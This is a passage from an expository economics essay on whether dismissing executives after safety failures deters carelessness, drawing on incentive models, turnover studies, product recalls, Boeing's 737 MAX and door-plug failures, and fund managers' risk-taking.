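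The remedy also requires an event that tests careful and careless firms at the same time. A hurricane might test all the refineries on a coast, but a corroded pipe usually fails by itself, and its failure doesn't test the pipes at the refinery next door. Much of industrial safety may have no equivalent of the earthquake.

### Penalties beyond the job, and hidden disasters

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the manager loses only the stake if there is a disaster, and can't conceal what happened. Two simple changes to their formula relax these assumptions, although the resulting calculations are not from their paper.

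First, suppose a disaster also brings a personal penalty worth 10 to the manager, such as a fine. The manager now gambles only if 2 is more than 5% of (w + 10), so the threshold falls from 40 to 30. Such a penalty can deter even managers with little left to lose at work, because it doesn't depend on the stake, but it would have to be worth 40 to deter someone with no stake at all.

Second, suppose there is no such penalty but the manager has a 20% chance of hiding the disaster and keeping the job. This is more plausible for a toxic leak than for an explosion. The manager then expects to lose the stake only 80% of the time, and the threshold rises to 50. If P is the penalty and q is the chance of hiding the disaster and escaping all consequences, the manager gambles when

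w < λρ ÷ [δ(1 − q)] − P

With both the penalty of 10 and the 20% chance of concealment, the threshold is 40 again. A penalty might increase concealment, since it gives the manager more reason to hide a disaster. If introducing the penalty raised the chance of successful concealment from zero to 40%, the threshold would be about 57, and managers would gamble more than without one.

### Making the company smaller

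When a manager's stake is low, owners could also reduce what the manager can gain from carelessness. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) studied a manager who can make large accidents rarer through effort that nobody else sees. One of their opening examples is BP's Texas City explosion. In their model, even careful managers sometimes have accidents, so dismissing the manager after every accident would be wasteful.

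Let B be what the manager gains each year by neglecting prevention, and Δ the resulting increase in the yearly chance of an accident. Biais and colleagues show that the manager will take care only if each accident reduces the manager's stake by at least B ÷ Δ. For example, if neglect is worth $100,000 a year to the manager and raises the yearly chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, each accident must cost the manager at least $5 million.

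A manager's $12 million stake would fall to $7 million after one accident, and to $2 million if another soon followed. Less than $5 million would then be left to take away, so the threat of a further reduction would be too weak to deter neglect. The solution is to shrink the company to 40% of its size. With fewer plants to inspect, the manager saves only $40,000 a year by neglecting them, so the loss needed to deter neglect falls to $2 million, which the manager still has.

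The manager also stops being paid after an accident. If there are no more accidents for long enough, the company can start to invest again and later resume paying the manager. Shrinking the company is a last resort because it gives up profitable business. In the example, a 60% chance of closing the company after the second accident would work equally well in theory, but a regulator is unlikely to decide a closure at random.

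An insurer, society at large or anyone else who bears the cost of accidents could impose such a contract. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), an earlier presentation of the model, suggests that the model could also apply to medical liability insurance and to the limits that investment banks place on their traders' positions. A bank that cuts a trader's limit after a large loss shrinks the trader's business in the same way.

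This may work less well in practice than in theory because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that everyone keeps to the contract, even though shrinking a profitable company after an accident hurts the people who have to order it. The second is that nobody else has the skills to run the business, which is more realistic for a small family firm than for BP. If a board can find another competent manager, hiring them may be cheaper than shrinking the company, because a new manager arrives with a full stake to lose.

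Profits are constant in the model, so only accidents reduce the manager's stake. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, disappointing profits reduce the stake, which leads the manager to gamble. The first model corresponds to dismissal for a safety failure and the second to dismissal for poor results, the two cases contrasted earlier.

### Gambling before anything has gone wrong

A manager can take bad risks without limited liability or a past failure. In Citci and Inci's model, the chief executive takes excessive risk to disguise their ability, even though they have not yet failed at anything and share in losses as well as profits.

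Owners might try to prevent this by giving the chief executive shares. In the earlier numerical example, if results are in millions of dollars, taking the risk reduces average profit by $400,000 and the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points. Even a chief executive who received the entire year's profit would therefore take the risk if keeping the job was worth more than $2 million to them. In other cases, the owners could afford to give enough shares to prevent the risk-taking, but tolerating it would cost them less.

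In Citci and Inci's model, a large severance payment discourages gambling because it makes dismissal less frightening. A bonus that the chief executive earns for moderate results and loses for very good or very bad ones also discourages it. After the 2008 crisis, American law barred companies that had taken government rescue money from paying bonuses or severance, but allowed long-term restricted stock. Citci and Inci argue that these rules could have encouraged the sort of risk-taking in their model.

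They expect the problem only where ability and the choice of project both substantially affect results, as in managing a portfolio or a start-up. They suggest that in high-tech research, ability may matter too much for any project to disguise it. Where an executive mainly follows set procedures, ability matters too little. When they allow for a range of abilities, the weakest executives are less likely to lose their jobs than those just below average, because a very weak executive who gets lucky can pass for a good one who was unlucky, while a slightly weak one is always recognised as slightly weak.

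This theory is about strategic risk more than tail risk. The disguise works only if the project is at least as likely to fail as to succeed, so that the board can blame a mediocre result on bad luck. A chief executive can't use a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an explosion to excuse mediocre results in years when no explosion happens.

### When caution turns into gambling

In the worked example, a loss of $2 million is the point where the manager switches from caution to gambling. If the bankrupt customer had cost the company $1.9 million, the safe project would still have saved the manager's job. Real managers don't know the cutoff exactly, and the change is probably more gradual, as it is for Goemans and Fey's leaders. But two managers with almost the same record could behave very differently if one thinks the job is safe and the other thinks it is lost.

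Higher pay can make executives more careful when they are far from the cutoff and more reckless when they are in danger of dismissal. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a larger stake, w, always makes the manager more careful, because w already allows for the chance of dismissal. V in the worked example is the value of the job if the manager keeps it. After the $4 million loss, V might still be $1 million, but w is close to zero unless the manager gambles. Raising the salary would then make the gamble more tempting, because gambling is the manager's only way to collect it.

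What the board monitors affects where a manager gambles as well as whether they do. If the board reviews every acquisition but never asks about maintenance, a manager desperate to keep their job can take risks only there.

Finally, gambling is attractive partly because the manager faces the same dismissal whether the failure is small or enormous. Suppose a result of minus 10 brought a further personal penalty, while a result of 6 brought only dismissal. A manager with a 1% share of profit and $1 million at stake would prefer the safe project to the coin toss only if the penalty exceeded $980,000. For the gamble with a 90% chance of saving the job and a 10% chance of losing $50 million, the penalty would have to exceed $8.6 million, because the manager would probably avoid it.

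## How often are executives removed after a safety failure, and is the organisation safer afterwards?

Most chief executives keep their jobs after the kinds of failure that researchers have counted, although we assumed in the earlier maintenance example that an accident would certainly end the manager's career.

Removals are difficult to count because no official list matches safety failures to the executives in charge at the time. Researchers have used substitutes, such as regulators' penalties, product recalls and bad press, but each includes some events that aren't safety failures.

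### After an environmental penalty

Lel's study of action by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers American companies from 2002 to 2020. In the working-paper version, *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes* (2023), 8.7% of chief executives lost their jobs in an average year. EPA action against the company raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points, to about 10.5%, a relative increase of 20.6%. The relative increase is 21.8% in the published article, according to *Toxic CEOs*, a summary by the Terry College of Business at Lel's university.

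Lel's figure of 8.7% looks too high to consist only of dismissals, and probably includes some people who left willingly. In Gentry and colleagues' database, about a quarter of departures were dismissals, and Lel compares his figure with a general turnover rate of 10.8% from another study. If the true dismissal rate was nearer 2% and all 18 extra departures were dismissals, EPA action would have almost doubled the risk of dismissal.

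For deterrence, the 1.8-percentage-point rise matters more than the relative increase. If the accident in the maintenance example raised the chance of dismissal by only 1.8 points, a manager with $25 million at stake would lose an expected $450 a year by skipping maintenance, instead of $25,000. A fatal explosion would surely raise a chief executive's risk of dismissal more than a typical EPA case does, but nobody has a comparable estimate for explosions.

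Chief executives also lost seats on other companies' boards. They held about 1.2 such seats on average, and the number fell by 3.09% after EPA action and by 7.94% within three years (the university's summary gives 3.4% and 8%). The three-year fall is roughly one lost seat for every ten or eleven chief executives. Those who lost their main job after EPA action were also less likely to lead another listed company within three years than those dismissed for other reasons.

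Whether the EPA had acted at all seemed to matter more than the size of the penalties. If boards treat small and large failures alike, the threat of removal does little extra to discourage the large ones. But the size of a fine may be a poor guide to the harm, and Lel points out that most of these fines were trivial for the companies. In the published version, Lel adds that shareholders were particularly concerned about violations that might lead to legal claims against the company later.

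### Why earlier studies found nothing

Two earlier studies looked at private lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2007, including environmental ones. Aharony, Liu and Yawson (2015) found that chief executives were no more likely to leave after an environmental lawsuit. Liu and co-authors (2016) found no change in chief executives' outside directorships either.

Lel offers two explanations. Anyone can file a lawsuit, and some lawsuits are frivolous, whereas the EPA acts on explicit breaches of the law. The lawsuit studies also stop before the period in which he finds most of the effect. EPA action raised the chance of dismissal by 0.1 percentage points from 2002 to 2009, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.6 points from 2010 to 2020.

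The difference in dates seems enough to explain the disagreement, since Lel's own data show almost no effect in the years closest to those covered by the lawsuit studies. The reason for the change around 2010 is less clear. BP's spill happened that year and the Volkswagen emissions scandal followed in 2015, while funds that invest on environmental and social grounds were growing quickly. Lel finds larger penalties for chief executives where such funds held more of the shares. If the funds are responsible and they later lose interest or sell their shares, the threat to chief executives could weaken again.

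Boards had also become less tolerant of misconduct in general. A commentary from Copenhagen Business School describes a survey in which ethical lapses accounted for 39% of forced departures, up from 10% in 2008. Poor financial results accounted for 35%. The survey counts mishandling an environmental disaster as an ethical lapse, but also bribery, insider trading and sexual misconduct.

The share of chief executive departures that are forced can also change quickly across companies. According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, it rose from 18.7% in 2017 to 36.8% in 2018, then fell to 21.9% by 2021. Exechange attributes these swings to the MeToo movement, trade tensions and the pandemic. A researcher who compared a company that had an accident in 2018 with one that had none in 2017 could easily mistake the general rise for an effect of the accident. Lel avoids this by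 comparing companies in the same industry and year.

### After a product recall

A recall is closer to a safety failure than many EPA cases are, because it usually means a product could hurt someone. In *CEO turnover after product-harm crises*, Paik, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that American companies were more likely to replace their chief executives after a recall. They were especially likely to do so if the recall was proactive and offered customers extensive remedies.

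This gives managers a reason to delay or limit recalls. Suppose an engineer tells the head of a toy company that a part might come loose and choke a child. If she recalls the toy at once and refunds everyone, she does what the public would want but puts her job at greater risk. If she waits for a regulator to force a recall, or offers only a replacement part, her job may be safer, and the toy may never be recalled.

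Companies may act fastest and offer the most when a defect is most dangerous, so the finding could mean that boards punish executives for the defect rather than for the prompt response. But managers deciding what to do about a defect see only who lost their jobs after earlier recalls, and could still conclude that responding promptly would put their own jobs at risk.

Paik and colleagues also found that companies with poor results or little financial flexibility were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after a recall. The same defect therefore puts a chief executive's job at greater risk when the company is already in trouble, which gives that executive more reason to hope nobody notices it.

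New chief executives seem more willing to announce recalls. Mayo, Ball and Mills studied 584 voluntary recalls at 125 listed consumer-product companies from 1992 to 2016. Their university's report, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), says recalls were 77% higher in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers think this is because a newcomer can blame the previous chief executive, particularly one who left with a damaged reputation. They have no data on whether anyone does this deliberately. A newcomer might also just review the products without the previous chief executive's assumptions.

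If blame is the reason, dismissing a chief executive helps by bringing in someone who can admit old mistakes without being blamed for them. This benefit would last only about three years. The company's safety figures would also look worse, because hazards the old chief executive had kept quiet about would become recalls under the new one.

The researchers suggest that the consumer-product regulator should copy the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to state when they first learned of a defect. For medical products, the average gap between awareness and recall is about 90 days. If that date were on record, a long-serving chief executive would find it harder to delay a recall, and a new one could more easily show who had delayed it.

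Managers can also protect themselves by making their company's accounts look better than they should. *Damage Control* (Jiang, Magnan and colleagues, 2018) found that companies that did this during a product crisis were less likely to lose their chief executives the following year.

### Bad publicity and bad luck

Walton (2022), in *What Do the Consequences of Environmental, Social and Governance Failures Tell Us*, used a broader measure of failure, an index of bad news about each company. The index comes from RepRisk, a commercial database that scans more than 80,000 news sources for reports on 28 issues, from local pollution to child labour. Walton followed 2,581 listed American companies from 2007 to 2018.

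The index averaged 0.13. When it was 0.25 higher, the chief executive was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to leave that year. Of the three kinds of news Walton separated, only environmental news had a statistically significant effect, and it was only just significant. Some departures were probably voluntary, as in Lel's study, although Walton excluded deaths, takeovers and retirements under a fixed policy.

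Departures became more likely when more influential outlets carried the story, but not measurably more likely when the event was more severe. Walton warns that the effects of coverage and severity are hard to separate, because severe events attract bigger outlets. Still, the finding gives some support to the view, which Dudley may have held, that Hayward's main mistake at BP was talking to reporters.

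Bad news had almost no effect on whether newly arrived chief executives left. For a chief executive with ten years in the job, Walton's estimates imply that the same rise of 0.25 in the bad-news measure increased the chance of leaving by about 3.7 percentage points. This fits the recall evidence, since a long-serving chief executive can't blame a predecessor.

Chief executives were also no less likely to lose their jobs after bad news if their companies had recently done well on the stock market or had good ratings for social responsibility. This is only weak evidence that boards judge by what happened and give no credit for earlier precautions, because the ratings depend partly on what companies disclose about themselves. A company could earn a good rating by writing impressive policies without ever inspecting its equipment.

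Boards also seem to punish managers for things they couldn't have prevented. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Jenter and Kanaan examined 3,365 chief executive departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards don't fully ignore industry-wide slumps. When an industry's performance fell from among the best tenth to among the worst tenth, chief executives were twice as likely to be forced out. Under the learning model described earlier, a board should ignore such a slump because it provides no information about the board's own manager.

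Some of these dismissals could be sensible, since a slump may reveal weak managers whom a boom had protected. But the size of the effect is a problem for anyone relying on dismissal to make companies safer. The head of an oil company can often prevent an environmental penalty by taking care, but may be at greater risk from a fall in the oil price, which they cannot prevent.

Punishing a manager for an accident that was partly bad luck is easier to defend than punishing one for an industry slump, which is no evidence of carelessness. The board can't see how much care the manager took, but careful managers have fewer accidents, so an accident is some evidence that the manager was careless.

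Executives are dismissed more often after some failures than others. *A changing of the guard* (2005) found that companies that had to correct their published accounts were nearly twice as likely as similar companies to replace their top leaders. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison with Lel's increase of about a fifth, but boards might plausibly react more strongly when shareholders are misled, because shareholders elect them.

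### What happens after the chief executive leaves

Walton also tested whether companies that replaced their chief executive after bad news did better than companies that kept theirs. In the table of his estimates, the middle column shows the change that goes with a one-point rise in the index. The last column shows how much that change differs if the chief executive left. The standard error, in brackets, measures the estimate's uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

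| Outcome | Change after bad news | Difference if the chief executive left |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | −0.144 | +0.150 (0.097) |
| Share returns | −0.083 | +0.064 (0.094) |
| Employment growth | −0.044 | −0.015 (0.028) |
| Bad-news index over the next four years | −0.070 | +0.001 (0.010) |

Walton reports no evidence that replacing the chief executive softened the damage, but this result is weak for sales. If accurate, the estimated effect of +0.150 on sales growth would cancel the whole loss, and the estimated effect on share returns would cancel about three-quarters of the fall. Both estimates are too uncertain to rely on, but they don't show that replacement is useless to shareholders.

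The result for later incidents is more informative. For a company whose index had reached 0.5 in a very bad year, the estimates are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.01 in either direction over the next four years. The results over two and three years are similar. If new chief executives had greatly changed the average company's bad news, Walton would probably have detected it.

But bad news is an imperfect measure of danger. A company with a corroding pipeline gets no coverage for it until the pipe leaks. Four years is also short compared with the time between major accidents. Journalists may watch a company more closely after a scandal. And if new chief executives admit more old mistakes, as the recall study suggests, a company could become safer while its index stayed the same.

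*Meet the new boss*, a university thesis, used data on official penalties instead of news. It covered the S&P 1500, the same group of American companies as Gentry and colleagues' database, from 2000 to 2024. Companies that dismissed their chief executive after misconduct were not significantly less likely to commit another violation at any given time. This is one student's work and may have missed a modest benefit, but the result is consistent with Walton's study, which used different data.

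### Does it matter who takes over?

Connelly and co-authors (2022) found that misconduct was less common under new chief executives with certain characteristics. *Meet the new boss* tested whether this still held when the previous chief executive had been dismissed for misconduct. It found that neither successors from outside the company nor those affiliated with charities did significantly better.

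One possible reason is that a chief executive who arrives after a disaster has less influence over which risks the company takes than one who arrives in a calm year. The new executive inherits old equipment, angry regulators and a large bill, and may have to spend the first year on legal disputes.

Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) found in *Of Scapegoats and Signals* that companies which appointed an outsider as chief executive after financial wrongdoing gained 3.85% on the stock market. Investors reacted worst when the company named an interim chief executive or no successor.

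Later work by some of the same researchers separates failures of competence from failures of integrity (Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues, 2021, *Connelly, Ketchen, Gangloff, Shook on Investor Reactions to Firing CEOs*). It found that investors welcomed outsiders after either kind of failure. They were indifferent to insiders and interim appointments after a failure of competence, but after a failure of integrity they disliked insiders and welcomed interim appointments. The result for interim appointments is hard to reconcile with the earlier work, since misleading investors about the accounts would seem to be a failure of integrity.

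None of this measures safety, because a share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Investors might welcome a new chief executive because they think regulators and customers will now be more forgiving, so a board could have a good financial reason to dismiss someone even if the dismissal prevents no accidents.

Directors also have reasons not to dismiss a chief executive. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports Swiss research on directors who stood for re-election after forcing out a chief executive. The votes shareholders withheld from them rose by nearly 20% on average and stayed higher for three years. This happened only when the dismissal suggested poor governance, for example because the board had monitored badly and then acted late. Many dismissals after a safety failure probably fit that description, so directors who ignored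 the warning signs may find it easier to defend the chief executive than to admit they should have stepped in earlier.

### Boards don't choose at random

The studies of what happens after a dismissal have a more basic weakness, because boards may be most likely to dismiss the chief executive at companies with the worst underlying problems. Those companies would have more accidents than others no matter who ran them.

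Suppose 100 companies have each had a serious accident. Half were unlucky, and each has a 10% chance of another within four years. The other half are badly run, and each has a 30% chance. The boards can partly tell the two groups apart, so they replace the chief executive at 40 of the badly run companies but only 10 of the unlucky ones. Suppose also that a new chief executive cuts the chance of another accident by a third.

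Among the 50 companies that changed leader, about 17% would have another accident, compared with 26% if they had kept their chief executives. But only 14% of the 50 companies that kept theirs would have another accident, so a researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that dismissal did nothing or made matters slightly worse.

Walton's method removes part of this problem by comparing each company with itself in other years, so a company that is always dangerous doesn't distort the results. A company that has recently become more dangerous, and whose board has noticed, can still distort them.

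The bias could also make dismissal look better than it is, because a new chief executive may get credit for the effect of extra inspectors hired in the same month. An unusually bad year also tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In Walton's data, the index over the four years after a bad year was slightly lower than usual for the same company, even when nobody had been replaced.

The risk of dismissal may also lead to failures. *CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance* (Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek, 2024) found that companies whose chief executives were at higher risk of dismissal had more environmental and social controversies. Some failures that seem to have led to dismissals could therefore have been caused by executives who already expected to lose their jobs.

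A cleaner test would use cases where the chief executive left soon after an accident for an unrelated reason, such as illness. Even then, it would show only whether replacing the chief executive makes the organisation safer, not whether the threat of dismissal makes anyone more careful.

### Boeing's two changes of chief executive

Boeing replaced its chief executive after a safety failure, had another failure, and replaced its chief executive again. A single company can't show the average effect of dismissal, but official investigators examined Boeing in unusual detail.

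In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The final report of the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

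Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash and a week after the company announced it would suspend production of the aircraft. The board said the change was necessary to restore confidence in the company. Muilenburg received no severance pay but left with pension benefits and shares worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a regulator's charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

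His successor, David Calhoun, had been on Boeing's board since 2009 and had helped oversee the company while it developed the 737 MAX. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded in the United States until November 2020 and made Boeing redesign the flight-control software to compare two sensors. This fixed the hazard that had caused the crashes, but any chief executive who wanted to sell the aircraft again would have had to make the same change.

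On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to allow a repair and closed it without putting the bolts back. Because the work was not recorded as required, no one knew to check it.

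In its final report (2025), the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing deal with repeated problems in how it recorded the removal of parts. Those problems began at least ten years before the accident, before Muilenburg became chief executive in 2015, and continued after he was dismissed.

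The dismissal may still have made Calhoun more careful about flaws in aircraft design, the hazard that had ended Muilenburg's career. Missing factory paperwork is a different hazard, and much harder for a chief executive to see. After the crashes, Congress ordered the FAA to set up an expert panel. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that some employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

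In March 2024 Calhoun announced he would leave by the end of the year. The head of the commercial aircraft division left immediately, and the chairman of the board said he would not stand for re-election. Boeing presented Calhoun's departure as his own decision, so, like Hayward's, it is hard to classify.

This time the board chose an outsider, Kelly Ortberg, the former head of the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins. By the time he took over in August 2024, the FAA had also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. This is close to shrinking the company, the last resort in Biais and colleagues' model. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. If Boeing's factories made fewer mistakes in between, it would be hard to separate Ortberg's effect from that of building aircraft more slowly under closer inspection.

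## Do executives who fear for their jobs take fewer risks?

Dismissing a chief executive may also frighten the heads of other companies. Connelly, Li and colleagues (2020), in *CEO dismissal*, found that after an S&P 1500 company dismissed its chief executive, the chief executives of competing firms took fewer strategic risks. They cut back on research, acquisitions and capital spending, according to Harbert College's *Research* (2020), a summary by the business school where two of the researchers work.

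The study uses a form of synthetic control, a method for estimating what a company would have done without the dismissal. For each competitor, the researcher combines other companies in proportions that reproduce the competitor's past. Suppose a competitor has been spending 5% of its sales on research, and two companies with no dismissal nearby spend 4% and 8%. A mixture of three-quarters of the first and one-quarter of the second also spends 5%. If the competitor cuts its spending to 4.5% after the dismissal while the mixture's rises to 5.2%, the estimated effect of the dismissal is a fall of 0.7 percentage points.

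The method can go wrong if the competitor and the dismissed executive's company had the same bad luck. Falling demand might lead one board to fire its chief executive and other companies to cut their budgets, even if nobody was afraid. Connelly and colleagues also ran an experiment with top executives. ERIM's *CEO Dismissal*, the abstract of a talk on the research, describes it as a policy-capturing study, in which participants make decisions about a series of invented situations and the researcher varies the details to see which of them matter. This avoids the problem because an invented rival can lose its chief executive in a healthy industry. But decisions about invented companies have no consequences for the executives making them, so the experiment is better evidence that the fear exists than of how much it changes real budgets.

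The effect was stronger when the two companies sold similar products, and weaker at companies whose rules shield management from shareholders, for example by staggering the election of directors so that investors can't replace them all at once. The second finding is more useful for telling fear from bad luck, because a slump in demand would also hit companies with well-protected executives.

Connelly and colleagues left out dismissals for personal or organisational misconduct, because they thought other executives might not see themselves in such cases. A dismissal after a refinery explosion could be the kind they left out or the kind they kept. The head of another oil company may decide that her dismissed rival was careless and that she has nothing to learn. But if her refineries are of the same age and design, she may feel as exposed as the executives whose companies sold similar products.

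*Spillover effects of CEO performance-induced removal on competitor CEOs' firms' financial policies* (Saif-Ur-Rehman, Hussainey and Khan, 2023) partly confirms the result. The study examined removals for poor performance among S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2018. Competitors reduced their capital spending, but their research spending did not change significantly. Their dividends rose, and so did their return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. Saif-Ur-Rehman and colleagues see a "bright side" in executives' fear for their jobs, whereas Connelly and colleagues describe executives who pass up opportunities for growth.

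Both studies found that capital spending fell, and this is the hardest of the changes to interpret for safety. Capital spending pays for new plants and for replacing corroded pipes in old ones, so budget cuts like BP's at Texas City could look like caution in such data. Putting off replacements can also raise the current year's return on assets.

### Executives who are easier to fire

Researchers can also compare executives with more and less secure jobs. Chakraborty, Sheikh and Subramanian (2007), in *Termination risk and managerial risk taking*, found that a 10% increase in their measure of dismissal risk was associated with a 5% to 23% fall in the volatility of the median company's share returns (how widely they swing).

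Companies often encourage risk-taking with stock options, which become very valuable if the share price soars but can't fall below zero in value if it collapses. The researchers also found that the fear of dismissal seemed to cancel this encouragement for chief executives who were more likely to lose their jobs if an investment failed.

A link between dismissal risk and stable share prices doesn't prove that fear made executives cautious, because the stability could instead have raised the dismissal risk. In Holmström's learning model, a board learns more about its manager's ability from results when luck plays little part in them. Boards of stable companies might therefore be more willing to dismiss a chief executive after a bad year.

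Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, followed individual chief executives at the same company as their employment contracts ran down. Dismissing someone early in a fixed-term contract is expensive. For example, Morgan Stanley signed a five-year contract with John Mack in 2005 that promised him a year's total pay for each year remaining if it dismissed him without cause. He received $45 million for 2006, so dismissing him that year would have cost over $182 million. By 2009 the cost would have fallen to $45 million if his pay had stayed the same.

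Cziraki and Xu collected 3,954 such contracts, which began between 1992 and 2008. Each year closer to expiry raised the chance of the chief executive's departure by 21%, so a 10% chance with two years left would become about 12% with one year left. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of departure went with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share price's daily volatility, or about 6% of the 3% average. The companies also invested less, but they didn't borrow less, and their profits and share returns hardly changed.

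The researchers found no sign that executives gambled for resurrection, meaning that they took big risks to rescue themselves from failure, even when their estimated risk of losing the job was high. But time left on a contract is a weak test of that theory, because an executive near the end of a contract isn't necessarily failing. The results were similar when the researchers instead used past performance to predict which executives would leave.

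A survey of chief executives suggests the opposite. For *Disentangling Compensation and Employment Risks Using the Behavioral Agency Model* (2007), Larraza-Kintana, Wiseman and colleagues wrote to the heads of all 1,184 companies that had listed their shares in America between 1993 and 1995. About 9% replied. Those whose jobs were less secure reported taking more risks. The researchers had expected this, because psychologists have found that people who face a probable loss often gamble to avoid it.

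However, the risk-taking may have caused the fear, since an executive who has staked the company on one new product has good reason to feel insecure. The survey also measured risk as the executives saw it, and a frightened person may describe an ordinary decision as dangerous. The companies were mostly small and young, and the median chief executive earned $364,000 a year. They may have behaved differently from S&P 1500 companies, but the disagreement could equally come from the difference between asking executives about risk and measuring it from the share price.

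The survey also found that executives who saw a danger of losing part of the pay they lived on took fewer risks, while those in danger of losing their jobs took more. If that holds generally, threatening a bonus that executives count on could make them more cautious, while threatening their jobs could lead them to take more risks.

Volatility also barely changes when a rare but serious accident becomes more likely. Shares that move by 3% a day, the average in Cziraki and Xu's sample, have an annual volatility of about 47.62%. Suppose the manager of such a company skips maintenance and creates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that would destroy 40% of the company's value. Even if investors fully understood the danger, annual volatility would rise only to about 47.64%. The 6% fall in volatility that Cziraki and Xu associate with job insecurity is more than a hundred times larger.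 An executive could therefore become much more careless about accidents while appearing more cautious in studies that rely on share prices.

Cziraki and Xu mention a study that comes closer to a safety hazard. Gormley and Matsa (2011) examined companies that suddenly risked enormous losses because scientists had identified a chemical their workers had already handled as a cause of cancer. The managers responded by buying unrelated businesses with plenty of cash. These purchases made the companies less likely to collapse, which protected the managers' jobs but did nothing for the workers. The finding also complicates the evidence on acquisitions, because Connelly and colleagues treat fewer acquisitions as a sign of caution, whereas these frightened managers made more of them.

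### Young fund managers

Investment funds are useful for this kind of research because outsiders can see much more of the risk a manager takes than they can in a company. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers of American share funds in the early 1990s. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager left a fund and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or reappeared managing less money. About 15.5% of managers met this definition each year, including some who probably left by choice.

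A manager of average age, about 44, whose results were 10 percentage points below average was 7 percentage points more likely to be out of the job. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. The learning model predicts this difference because young managers have shorter records, but older managers might be harder to remove for other reasons.

Young managers also lost more job security by trailing the market than they gained by beating it. For those under 45, each percentage point behind the market raised the chance of termination by 1.72 points, while each point ahead lowered it by only 0.32. If a young manager made a bet that was equally likely to leave the fund 10 points ahead of the market or 10 points behind, losing would raise the chance of termination by 17.2 points and winning would lower it by 3.2, an average increase of 7 points. The manager therefore has a reason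 to refuse the bet, even though investors would on average neither gain nor lose. Older managers' chance of termination varied much less with performance, and the effects of trailing and beating the market weren't reliably different in size.

Young managers also put their jobs at risk by investing unconventionally. Among 35-year-olds whose funds trailed the market, a manager whose mix of industries differed from other funds' by one standard deviation more than average was 4.5 percentage points more likely to be out of the job than a more conventional manager with the same result. Among those who beat the market, the estimated difference was 2 points, which could be chance.

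Jeff Vinik's time running Fidelity's Magellan fund suggests that experienced managers can face the same problem. In 1995 he beat 80% of comparable funds, but the press criticised him for holding so many technology shares. He then moved heavily into cash and bonds, fell behind the market in 1996 and left that year. Chevalier and Ellison quote the *New York Times*'s view that his methods had got him into more trouble than his results had.

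Young managers did behave more cautiously. Managers ten years younger took about 7% less unsystematic risk, the part of a fund's ups and downs that the market as a whole doesn't explain. A manager ten years younger than average also held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the typical fund's. Chevalier and Ellison cite other researchers' findings that young stock analysts stay closer to the consensus and tend to publish their forecasts later than older analysts do.

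These differences in behaviour are small, given that a ten-year age difference can double the penalty for a bad result. Bonuses may have offset the effect of that penalty, but Chevalier and Ellison had no data on the managers' pay contracts. Age is also an imperfect measure of how much managers fear losing their jobs, since a 55-year-old may have more savings than a 35-year-old and know more about their own ability.

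Fund managers' tendency to copy the typical fund matters more for safety than the fall in risk, because copying can keep an unsafe norm in place, as it did among the bus companies that all inspected their brakes once a year.

### When fear outweighs the bonus

Fund managers usually earn more as their funds grow. A fund that finishes the year near the top attracts a lot of new money, while one that finishes near the bottom loses comparatively little. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk in the second half of the year to try to catch up. But that manager is also the most likely to lose their job if the second half goes badly.

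Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, examined whether fear of losing their jobs or the prospect of higher pay had more influence on fund managers' risk-taking. They used almost 19,000 yearly observations of American share funds from 1980 to 2003. Managers who were behind at midyear increased their risk more than those who were ahead when markets were rising, but less when markets were falling. The difference was larger when the market rose or fell more sharply.

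In a rising market, investors put a lot of new money into funds, so managers whose funds finish near the top are paid well. Few funds close, and a dismissed manager can easily find work at one of the many new ones. In a falling market, even the best funds attract little money, while weak ones close and jobs become scarce. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the bonus matters more to managers than the fear of dismissal in a rising market, and less in a falling one.

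The study can't fully separate the effects of bonuses and job security, because the market changes both together. Managers might be more careful in a falling market only because they have less to gain. Still, a manager who can easily find an equally good job loses little by being dismissed, so the threat of dismissal should have the least effect in booming industries. Companies in those industries may also be expanding fastest and have the least time to check their equipment.

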